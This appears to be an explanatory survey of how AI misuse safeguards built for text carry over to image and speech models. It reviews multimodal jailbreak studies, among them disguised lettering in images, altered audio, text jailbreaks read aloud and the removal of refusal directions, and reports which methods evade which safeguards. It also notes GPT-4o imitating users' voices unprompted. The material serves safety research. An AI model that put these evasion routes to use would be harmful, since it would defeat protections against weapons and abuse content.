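# Text-trained misuse safeguards and image, audio and video models

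## How text safeguards work and what new media change

Misuse safeguards are the measures that developers of AI models take to keep people from using those models to do harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers first built them for large language models, which at the time took in and produced only text, so a text filter covered everything a user sent and everything the model returned. Many current models also accept photographs, speech and video, and some generate images or hold spoken conversations. Researchers call each of these kinds of input and output a modality.

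OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of their safeguards, and the two designs are very similar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* starts earlier, with writing policies, and also ends with detection, through a search for new kinds of misuse. Neither company claims that any single layer is enough on its own.

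### One request, four layers

Take a person who types a request for help in producing a toxin.

The model itself is one safeguard. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The developer then gives it refusal training, which uses harmful requests and acceptable responses to them to teach the model to decline or give only the safe part of an answer. Refusal training works on the whole conversation, but it can only change the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards at launch, gives scores for this layer alone. On biology prompts held out of training, Astra scored 0.998 for safe answers to severe requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones, meaning requests that could serve legitimate research or weapons work.

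Jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, are harder to stop. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is why other layers of safeguards are needed.

A classifier is a separate model, or a part added to the main one, that judges whether content breaks a policy. The prompt classifier gets the toxin request before the main model has written anything, and it can block the request or send it on for a closer look. Checking only some requests closely keeps the amount of computation manageable. At OpenAI, a fast classifier decides only whether a message touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower safety reasoning model uses a written policy to place the main model's response in a taxonomy of threats, and blocks high-risk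 responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built by Anthropic's researchers. In one version, a first stage that used little compute passed about a tenth of traffic to a second stage that used more. The first stage can wrongly flag messages fairly often, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

If the toxin request gets past both the prompt classifier and the model's own training, the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's earlier system, which Sharma and colleagues (2025) presented in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had one classifier that checked the prompt and another that checked the answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in that split. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces across a long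 prompt, or have the model answer in substitute wording that made sense only to someone who had the question.

The repair was a single exchange classifier, which checks each stretch of the answer together with the prompt that led to it. When Anthropic had people attack both systems, they found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, so the rate fell by about half. That comparison is uncertain because the new rate rests on only two vulnerabilities. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers give reasons to think this mattered little. An improvement is still plausible, because a filter that checks the prompt and answer separately cannot catch a harm that appears only when they are read together. The same problem arises when an image replaces the prompt or the answer, as discussed below.

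Both companies have also begun to monitor activations, the numbers a network computes to produce each word. When OpenAI's system detects a suspicious pattern, it pauses the stream of text to the user and resumes it if a separate check finds the content harmless. Cunningham and colleagues favour such probes because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, and so add almost no computation. But the patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

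The last layer works on accounts. Automated systems, and in some cases human reviewers, examine an account's activity over time. Unlike filters, they can put the account under closer monitoring, move it to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI justifies this layer for biology with the hypothesis that someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting, so one bad answer matters less than a series of them. Anthropic likewise pairs real-time classifiers with offline monitoring, and adds a bug bounty and a rapid response programme for new jailbreaks, according to its report on safeguards for its ASL-3 deployment standard.

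### How pictures and sound enter a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. It does all later computation on those vectors.

A picture has no tokens to look up, so the model needs an encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors. Sound has an encoder too. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the general scheme in three steps. The encoder *E* for each medium turns an input *X* into a set of features, *Z* = *E*(*X*). A fusion function combines the features from all the media into one joint representation, and a decoder produces the output from it.

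In a simple form of fusion, an encoder's vectors generally have the wrong length and layout for the language model, so a small trained layer, the projection, converts them into the space that text tokens use. The model then processes them and the vectors of the typed words as one sequence. A photograph of a dog and the typed word "dog" may end up as similar vectors, but the photograph is never converted into text, so a text filter placed in front of the model receives only the typed words.

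Voice shows the difference most clearly because developers have built it both ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. This design is called a cascaded pipeline. Its successor, which OpenAI launched with GPT-4o in 2024, runs on an omni-model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) defines this as one network, trained end to end, that processes all inputs and outputs, whether text, images or audio. GPT-4o answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average.

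The cascade is the worse product design because it was slow and, as OpenAI concedes, "information could be lost across models". But it has some safety benefits. Both the request and the reply exist as text at some point in the chain, so existing text filters can be applied unchanged. Anything the transcript omits, such as tone of voice or background noise, never reaches the language model and so cannot influence it. An omni-model keeps this information and produces no transcript along the way, so a developer who wants to use a text filter must run a transcription model alongside it.

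GPT-Live, a voice model from July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, so there is no finished prompt to check before the answer starts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the checks run on inputs and outputs during the conversation. Harder questions go to a separate flagship model in the background, where that model's own safeguards apply.

### Three ways a text filter can miss

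Harmful content may never appear as text. If a rule banned teaching people to fold paper cranes, a model could break it by answering a request with wordless drawings of each fold, captioned "Enjoy!", and a text filter would not flag the caption. Text filters can miss content in generated audio for the same reason. OpenAI notes that a transcript does not capture background noises, sound effects or an answer in the wrong voice.

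A text version of speech can lose some of the meaning. If a man unwraps an ugly jumper and says "Lovely, thanks" through his teeth, the transcript has the right words but not the tone that shows he doesn't mean them. Converting text to speech also loses information, and this affects safety tests. To test GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI had a speech synthesiser read existing written test questions aloud. The company warned that this loses something when a text relies on white space or symbols, and that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real users. A good score on such a test is therefore evidence about clean, synthetic speech, and may not carry over to real conversations.

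The harm may also appear only when two media are combined. For example, someone might send a photograph of a birthday cake in a cupboard with the message "Tell Anna what's in here." The photograph and the message are each harmless, but together they spoil the surprise. More generally, Jain and colleagues point out that threats to multimodal models arise from the interaction between media as well as from weaknesses in how a model handles any one of them. OpenAI's image tests for Astra use disallowed requests that combine text and images. The exchange classifier was a response to the same problem within text.

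These failures need different fixes. A better transcription model would help with the jumper, but not with the paper crane, which needs an image classifier, or with the cake. Separate text and image classifiers would still miss the cake, and only a check that considers the text and image together could catch it.

Claims about speech rest on much less research than claims about images and video. Of the 65 studies whose test results Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

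### Dangerous knowledge and harms of the medium

A text filter can let through two different kinds of harm, and the evidence for one does not apply to the other.

One risk is that new media can convey dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cyber attacks, subjects that already worry developers of text models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company tried to get its image generator to draw, for example, infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially helpful, so OpenAI applied the precautions it reserves for models with high capability in biology, including a biological-risk policy written for images. The company saw no meaningful cyber risk in the product, since an image model cannot write and run code.

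The other sort of harm depends on the medium. A cloned voice is harmful because it sounds like a particular person, whatever words it speaks. A sexual or political deepfake is harmful because it looks real. GPT-4o could generate a voice from a short clip, and in rare cases during testing it began imitating the user's own voice unprompted, which a transcript would not have shown.

For dangerous knowledge, the developer already has a policy, a taxonomy and trained classifiers, and needs only to convert the content into a form they can handle. A rough description of a picture is often enough, because a paraphrased recipe still contains the dangerous information. A description of a deepfake or cloned voice, however, leaves out the realistic likeness or sound that causes the harm. Account review also helps less with these fakes. OpenAI's case for it in biology assumes that a weapon-maker would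 need many exchanges, but one convincing fake can harm its victim as soon as it circulates, so the filter has to catch it the first time.

Some content falls in between because both the words and the voice matter. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o's output, reasoning that it may be more evocative or harmful aloud than in writing.

### How developers measure a safeguard

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones. A classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and 20 of the legitimate ones, and the system blocks everything flagged.

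Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 of 110, or about 82%. The over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that are blocked or declined, is 2%. If the model itself declines six of the ten harmful requests that the classifier missed and answers the other four, the attack success rate is 4%. This is the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful answer. Unlike recall, which measures only the classifier, the attack success rate in this example measures the whole system.

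A classifier's precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, depends heavily on the mix of harmful and legitimate requests. In real traffic with 100 harmful requests among a million legitimate ones, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones would flag 90 harmful requests and 20,000 legitimate ones, a precision below half of one percent. The same classifier could have high precision on a test set rich in harmful items, so that figure is a poor guide to what users will experience.

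For that reason, developers also report how often a safeguard stops ordinary traffic. The system of Sharma and colleagues refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for their later system in a trial on production traffic.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. The 17.1% that Astra did not refuse is not an attack success rate, because SecureBio had already observed that GPT-5.6 Sol's non-refusals varied a good deal in how risky they were.

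Reported safeguard performance also depends on which images are counted. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught 658 of 685 violating images, a recall of 96.1%. It also reports that 99.1% of outputs were safe, a figure that counts all 3,112 images the test prompts produced, most of which broke no rule. Both percentages reflect the same 27 violating images that the safeguards missed.

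## How far refusal training on text carries over to images and speech

Refusal training has the best chance of any safeguard of working on images and speech without modification, because the network that learned to decline written requests also processes the vectors that represent photographs and recordings. If a spoken request for a toxin recipe puts the model in much the same internal state as the typed one, the model should decline both without extra training on speech.

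Researchers disagree about how often refusals trained on text carry over to images and speech. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that refusals carried over from text to GPT-4o's speech almost intact. In October 2025 a team of testers reported that models with almost no failures in text gave harmful answers to more than three quarters of requests on some subjects when the requests came in another form. The two groups tested very different inputs, which explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

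### OpenAI's test of spoken refusals

OpenAI converted its written safety questions to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model. GPT-4o answered in speech, and a rule-based classifier built for text graded transcripts of its answers.

The model gave harmful answers to about 5% of typed test requests and 7% of spoken ones ("not unsafe" scores of 0.95 and 0.93). It answered 81% of legitimate requests when they were typed and 82% when they were spoken ("not over-refuse" scores of 0.81 and 0.82). OpenAI concluded that its refusal training on text had "successfully carried over to audio output".

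An appendix to the same system card gives a second set of figures, which OpenAI does not reconcile with the first: 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech on "not unsafe", and 0.89 and 0.91 on over-refusal. It also scores six severe categories separately, including extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm, and speech did at least as well as text in all of them. The choice of questions mattered more than the medium, since the failure rate in text differs more between the two sets (5% against 1%) than it does between text and speech within either set.

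That is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. OpenAI skipped or rewrote questions that sound awkward aloud, such as equations and code, whose typed and spoken versions differ most. It also acknowledged that a bad result might come from Voice Engine misreading the question rather than from GPT-4o. It tested 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no overall difference in refusals, but its testers saw anecdotal signs that safety weakened with poor or noisy audio.

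Some requests that a model should refuse also can't be written as text, so text training has no equivalent refusal to carry over. A request to identify a stranger from their voice, for example, has to include the voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly to refuse such requests, and the share it correctly declined rose from 83% in an early version to 98% at launch.

### Where a spoken refusal comes from

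OpenAI's test measured only behaviour. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, examined the internals of five speech models. Each model has a speech front end attached to a language model that had already had safety training, so a refusal could depend on either part.

The method builds on earlier research into text models. Researchers average a model's activations at one layer over many harmful requests, do the same for benign requests, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. The earlier research found that models largely stop refusing when researchers remove the component of the activations along this direction. Removal can therefore also show which places in a model refusal depends on, since those are the places where removing the direction weakens refusal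 most.

Foo and Lee measured the strength of a refusal by how much a model preferred to begin its answer with a word such as "Sorry" rather than one such as "Sure". A synthetic voice read 588 harmful requests, each paired with a benign question on the same subject. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open omni-model from Alibaba, this refusal margin averaged 6.85 on harmful recordings. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the language model's 28 lowered the margin by 7.10, which eliminated it. Removing the corresponding direction at the projection, where speech enters the language model, lowered it by 0.013. The other four models showed the same pattern, with the largest effects in the middle and later layers of the language model.

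They then worked out the direction from typed prompts alone and removed it while the model was processing speech. This had 0.99 times the effect of removing the direction learned from speech. Removing the speech direction while the model was processing text worked less well, at 0.73. The best available explanation of OpenAI's result is therefore that the model refuses speech with much the same machinery it uses to refuse text.

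Two things weaken the finding. Every recording was a word-for-word reading, so the models may have relied on something like an internal transcript. The benign questions also came from templates, while the harmful ones read like ordinary requests. When Foo and Lee used naturally phrased benign questions instead, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79, so much of the original effect may reflect phrasing rather than harm. The remaining effect was still far larger than the effect at an early layer.

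A speech model can also inherit its language model's refusal mechanism and still refuse unreliably. In a separate behavioural test, with nothing removed from the models, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests, DeSTA2.5 refused 87%, Ultravox 83%, Audio Flamingo 3 68% and Voxtral 60%. Foo and Lee dropped a sixth model because it refused almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 are both built on Qwen2.5-7B, yet Audio Flamingo 3 let through about a third of the requests. The way a developer adds speech to a language model can evidently damage refusals that worked before, or at least fail to preserve them.

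Results for pictures are similar but less clear-cut. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) also learned the refusal direction from text, but strengthened it instead of removing it. In three models that accept images, this made the model refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers, so the direction carried some information about pictures. But it also made the models refuse safe pictures. Strengthening it at one layer of Google's Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of them.

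All pictures share a component that shifted the activations partway towards refusal, whatever they showed, and this obscured the difference between safe and unsafe pictures. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the component from meaningless images of random colours and subtracted it. Unsafe pictures then shifted the activations towards refusal, and safe ones shifted them away from it. The finished method, which needed no unsafe pictures or videos for training, raised refusals on a video jailbreak test by 59.4% on Qwen3-VL. If that holds up, Qwen3-VL already had a usable signal that a video request was harmful, but the signal had little effect on its ordinary behaviour.

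### The same request in another form

The case against carryover comes mainly from tests that try to get past the model's refusals. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, started from 190 harmful written prompts: 60 on general harm, such as illegal weapons and hate speech, 100 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and 30 on child sexual exploitation. The researchers turned each prompt into three images and six recordings, which made 1,900 test items including the written prompts. The images showed wording from the request in unusual ways, so they were closer to pictures of text than to photographs. One recording was a plain synthetic reading, and the other five had simple changes to the sound.

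Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, GLM-4.5V from the Chinese company Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-4o received the images. The other three models, an audio version of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, received the recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmful.

Llama 4 had the worst image results. Typed prompts almost never succeeded against it, but altered images on CBRN subjects succeeded up to 89% of the time. On general harm the highest rate was 40.8%, and on child exploitation it was between 3% and 9%. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V did much better, with their worst CBRN rates between 17% and 24%. Those rates are still much higher than the text baseline, but well below the headline figure of 75%.

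Speech was safer only in some conditions. Prompts read aloud without changes to the sound almost never succeeded on most subjects, which fits OpenAI's result. But on CBRN they succeeded 19% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% against GPT-4o, and with altered sound the rate reached 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% for GPT-4o. Success rates for general harm mostly stayed below 10% even with altered sound. With one of the alterations, Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered 19 of 30 prompts on child exploitation (63.3%), though this is a small sample.

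Some of Kumar and colleagues' conclusions go further than their data. They write that the strongest methods exceed 70% on CBRN "across all models", which contradicts their results for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V on images. They also say that Gemini resists images and Llama 4 resists audio, although their list of models shows that they did not test Gemini on images or Llama 4 on audio. The results also depend on the judge, GPT-4.1, which classified 305 of Llama 4 Scout's 760 answers as harmful, including 155 that gave instructions with a warning. This classification does not establish whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon, which a language model is not especially well placed to judge.

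Still, judge error alone is unlikely to explain a jump from around 0% to 89%. The models refused typed requests but failed on altered versions that a person could still understand. For Llama 4 at least, refusals depended heavily on the form of the request.

*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison, with 520 harmful requests for each medium and the same meaning across media. In its tests, refusal carried over fairly well from one medium to another but weakened when a request combined two. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of requests in a single medium and about 75% of those that combined media, such as text with an image or text with a video. A second omni-model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, refused only about half of the combined requests.

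### A bound on the gap between speech and text

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, worked out a condition under which a model has to behave similarly in speech and text. The "alignment" in their title means that the model represents a sentence and a recording of it in nearly the same way, not that the model is aligned with human values. Designers of omni-models are aiming for this similarity between speech and text.

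Take a set of written prompts and a recording of each. Every prompt puts the model into some internal state. The written prompts therefore give a probability distribution over states, *P*<sub>text</sub>, and the recordings give another, *P*<sub>audio</sub>. Chen and colleagues measure the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P*<sub>audio</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>text</sub>) = the average, over states drawn from *P*<sub>audio</sub>, of log(*P*<sub>audio</sub> / *P*<sub>text</sub>)

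This is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as recordings produce states that written prompts rarely produce. The theorem is that if the divergence is at most δ, then for any class of outputs *U*,

|Pr(output in *U*, given audio) − Pr(output in *U*, given text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

The bound holds because the model, once in a given state, has a fixed probability of producing an output in *U*, whether speech or text put it there. Speech and text can therefore lead to different behaviour only to the extent that they lead to different states. The gap is at most the total variation distance between their distributions over states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of states. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

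If δ is 0.02, the gap is at most √0.01, or 0.10, so if 80% of a set of written jailbreaks succeed, at least 70% of the recordings will too. If δ is 2, the limit is √1, or 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so in that case the theorem doesn't narrow the range.

The proof holds whatever *U* contains. If *U* is the set of harmful answers to jailbreaks, the theorem implies that failures carry over. If *U* is instead the set of harmful answers to ordinary requests that the model nearly always refuses in text, the same algebra implies that refusals carry over. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests in text, with δ at 0.02, will answer at most 11% of them in speech. Chen and colleagues include this second version in an appendix. They treat a cascaded pipeline as the extreme case, with δ equal to zero, because its language model receives only text.

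The bound is a loose safety guarantee. Going from 1% to 11% would be a disaster for most developers, and guaranteeing a gap of no more than one percentage point would require a δ of 0.0002. The bound also applies to the average over a set of prompts, so a particular request can fail in speech and succeed in text if others do the opposite. A more important limitation is that the bound only compares recordings with their written equivalents. A recording with altered sound may produce quite different states, so a small δ measured on clean speech gives no assurance about altered recordings, which Chen and colleagues name as a key limitation. The bound can't be applied to a sound or photograph with no written equivalent, because there is no *P*<sub>text</sub> to compare it with.

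### What happened when written jailbreaks were read aloud

Chen and colleagues then ran the experiment on five omni-models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, the newer Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and a June 2025 audio version of GPT-4o. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and graded the answers with StrongReject, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how specifically and convincingly it complies. The figures below are average scores, not the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

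Plain requests scored 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so the refusals carried over. But the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase rose from 10% for typed requests to 26% for spoken ones, which suggests that the models were more often evasive or confused, though not more harmful.

Text jailbreaks also carried over to speech, though they became less effective. Three established kinds averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 when typed, and between 0.45 and 0.70 when a synthetic voice read the same prompts aloud. Four methods that other researchers had designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. An attacker with a good text jailbreak and a speech synthesiser therefore did about as well as one with a specialised audio method, and sometimes better.

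For two of the models the researchers also estimated the KL divergence, which allows a rough check of the theorem:

| Model | Kind of written jailbreak | Estimated KL | Largest gap the bound allows | Score typed | Score spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Persuasive argument | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Automatically discovered strategies | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
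| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Heavy formatting | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | Persuasive argument | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | Automatically discovered strategies | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni | Heavy formatting | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

In the two rows where the bound is informative, the observed gaps (0.09 and 0.25) fall within it. The bound applies to these scores as well as to probabilities because its proof requires only a quantity between 0 and 1. Prompts that rely on formatting lose it when read aloud, which probably explains the large gap between their typed and spoken versions.

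I would not lean on the estimates much further than that.

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergences between speech and text by compressing each internal state to 15 numbers and training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Compression can hide differences but not create them, so the true divergence may be larger. The measure also ranks the cases poorly. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, divergences of 0.22 and 3.33 came with nearly equal drops in score, 0.25 and 0.26.

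InteractiveOmni was an outlier. It represented speech and text very differently, and spoken jailbreaks worked much less well against it than typed ones. Qwen3-Omni, one of the two most capable models in the test, scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on the same spoken jailbreaks. Poor integration of speech seems to have protected InteractiveOmni by accident, and improving it would probably remove that protection.

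### Benchmarks that give the danger away

Text-only safety training once looked sufficient for images too. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that textual unlearning, which uses written examples to train a model out of producing harmful answers, made image-reading models safer than training on paired images and text did, and required much less data and computation.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw in the tests in *VLSBench*. In many benchmark items, the written question already states the danger that the picture shows, so a model can ignore the picture and still refuse correctly. For example, one item pairs a picture of gambling with a question about how to set up an online gambling site. They call this leakage, and count an item as leaking if a safety judge labels the picture and question together unsafe and also labels the question unsafe on its own.

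A safety classifier from Meta flagged 54.80% of the image-question pairs in the SafeBench benchmark, and 54.40% when given the questions alone. The difference was also below one percentage point in the three other benchmarks tested, so the images contributed almost nothing to the classifier's verdicts.

On tests like these, training on text works very well. The open model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 51.07% of the items in JailbreakV, another leaky benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals raised that to 95.75%, and the best method that used images reached 97.14%.

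Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question is harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B was safe on 6.6% of these before any safety training. Text-only fine-tuning raised the figure to 13.99%, while three kinds of training on images and text raised it to 21.26%, 27.01% and 35.47%. GPT-4o, with OpenAI's own training, was safe on 21.43%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 49.78%.

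The unlearning result fared worse. After textual unlearning in Hu and colleagues' run, LLaVA-1.5-7B was safe on 95.18% of JailbreakV, but it scored zero on two tests of general ability because it had started repeating itself. A gentler variant kept most of the model's ability but reached only 11.72% on the new benchmark. A different set-up might do less damage, but the original claim needs more support than leaky benchmarks can provide.

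Hu and colleagues conclude that training on images is preferable wherever leakage is absent. Their results for a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, are more favourable to text-only training. The model's score on the new benchmark rose from 13.77% to 67.42% with text-only training and to 78.39% with training on images and text, so text alone produced about five sixths of the improvement. However, most of the safe answers after text-only training were warnings, not refusals. Because the benchmark contains only dangerous pairs, it also can't show whether the model recognised the danger or had simply become more cautious about everything. The same training lowered the model's score on MMMU, a test of image understanding, from 50.11 to 43.78.

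A smaller experiment suggests that the medium is only part of the problem. On 200 items, Hu and colleagues replaced the picture with a written caption, so the models received only text. Safe answers rose from 16% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but fell from 17% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, answered safely on 33.5% of the captioned items. Captions should have fixed most of the failures if refusal training had failed only because the danger was in the image. But the models usually missed the danger in text too, because it came from combining two pieces that each looked harmless.

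### Reconciling the results

Results for GPT-4o support both sides of the argument, so they are the best place to look for a contradiction. OpenAI found harmful answers to 7% of spoken test requests, two points more than in text. Chen and colleagues, using a later version and plain requests, found average scores of 0.06 typed and 0.04 spoken. Kumar and colleagues found almost no harmful answers to plain readings on most subjects, but 25% on CBRN. If none of their other prompts had drawn a harmful answer, the rate across the whole set would be about 13%, which is not wildly different from OpenAI's figure.

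The mix of subjects doesn't fully explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the typed prompts, so reading the CBRN prompts aloud seems to have lowered its rate of safe answers by 25 points, while OpenAI measured a drop of two. The typed and spoken tests used different versions of GPT-4o, and 100 prompts scored by one automated judge are limited evidence. But the disagreement is unresolved, because none of the six severe categories that OpenAI reported separately is CBRN, and its average could hide a weakness in the subject where a failure would matter most.

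Outside that subject, the findings fit together reasonably well. A plain recording of a written request tends to put an omni-model into a state close to the one the text would produce, and the model refuses or fails much as it would in text. This explains OpenAI's scores, the near-perfect transfer that Foo and Lee found, and the spoken jailbreaks in Chen and colleagues' test. Altering the sound or appearance of the words moves the input away from what the refusal training covered and makes refusals unreliable, though how unreliable varies enormously between models. When the danger comes from combining media, training on text helps some models a good deal and others hardly at all, and training on examples that contain both media helps more.

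A text refusal score gives developers a fair estimate of how a well-integrated model will respond to clean speech on ordinary subjects, but a poor estimate for altered inputs, combinations of media and possibly CBRN questions. As models come to represent text and speech more similarly, improvements in text refusals should carry over to speech, but so should new text jailbreaks.

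## Checking the pictures and video that users send

Refusals learned from text work inconsistently when part of a request is in a picture, so developers also put checks around the model. An uploaded photograph may go through five safeguards in turn: a comparison with known illegal images, a search for written text, an image classifier, a check of the picture together with the question, and the model's own refusal.

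OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is an early public description of a system for checking the images users send. GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that could take in images. OpenAI describes extracting text from images, detecting explicit uploads and training the model to refuse, but does not mention comparing uploads with known illegal images.

### Known illegal images

Online platforms have long screened uploads for images of child sexual abuse by comparing perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits computed from a picture, and it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file. Software looks for a near match in a list of hashes of images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. For example, if the hashes are 64 bits long and the software accepts a match when two of them differ in at most 5 bits, a resized copy that differs from the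 original in 3 bits is a match. An unrelated picture would differ in about 32 bits.

False matches are rare, and nobody has to train a model to judge what a picture shows. But the list holds only pictures that someone has already found and reported, so the method misses new photographs and newly generated images. It also does little against dangerous knowledge, because anyone can redraw a diagram and give it a new fingerprint.

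### Written text inside a picture

A user can photograph a written request instead of typing it, so in 2023 OpenAI ran uploaded images through optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from images, and gave that text its own moderation scores.

OpenAI also made screenshots of written requests that the model should refuse, and GPT-4V and its safeguards together refused all of them. This result doesn't show how much the OCR check contributed, because the model was refusing too. Text in screenshots is also about the easiest kind to extract.

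Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested harder cases. (This is not the team that had a synthetic voice read written jailbreaks aloud.) They put each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set into several kinds of attack image from earlier research and sent them to five models. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

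| Kind of image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in plain lettering | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| Request in disguised lettering (two variants) | 81, 83 | 2, 0 | 90, 41 | 96, 95 | 78, 39 |
| Composite of many small pictures | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
| Invented scene that gives the request a context | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

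Against GPT-4o, plain lettering never worked, while disguised lettering worked about four times in five. The most likely reason is that the main model can read disguised lettering that simpler safeguards can't, though Chen and colleagues did not establish which layer stopped the plain version. If so, an OCR check protects a model only as long as the check reads at least as well as the model does. Models can resist disguised lettering, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

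These rates come from one attempt per request, scored by an automated judge that agreed with human graders 80% of the time. A judge from another company produced rates that differed by up to 18 points. Errors of that size could not explain an 80-point gap, but they could explain the difference between 24% and 29% on Qwen3-VL-8B.

In the largest test available, moving a request into a picture made it less likely to succeed, on average. For *MMJailBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 16 models 16,320 test items each, half with the instruction typed and half with the same instruction shown as an image. GPT-5 graded all 261,120 answers. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and pictured ones 40.6%. Misreading explains only a little of the gap. When the team excluded answers in which a model had misunderstood the request, the rates were 50.9% and 42.3%.

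Individual models varied widely around the average. Switching between typed and pictured instructions changed the success rate by 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 and 34.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The result also seems to clash with Kumar and colleagues' finding that Llama 4 refused typed requests and then answered up to 89% of altered images on some subjects, but the two tests worded their requests differently. Kumar and colleagues typed plain requests, which almost always failed. Wang and colleagues wrapped every request in a persuasive frame, such as a story or an academic exercise, and the typed version already succeeded half the time. A picture probably helps an attacker most when the typed request is undisguised.

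An OCR check also misses the many dangerous pictures that have no writing in them, and those whose writing is harmless until someone adds a question. And it can block legitimate uploads, such as a page from a student's history book or a threatening letter that someone wants help reporting.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each category in a policy, such as nudity or gore, and the developer decides what score is high enough to block. For GPT-4V, OpenAI reused the approach it already had for explicit uploads to DALL·E, its image generator.

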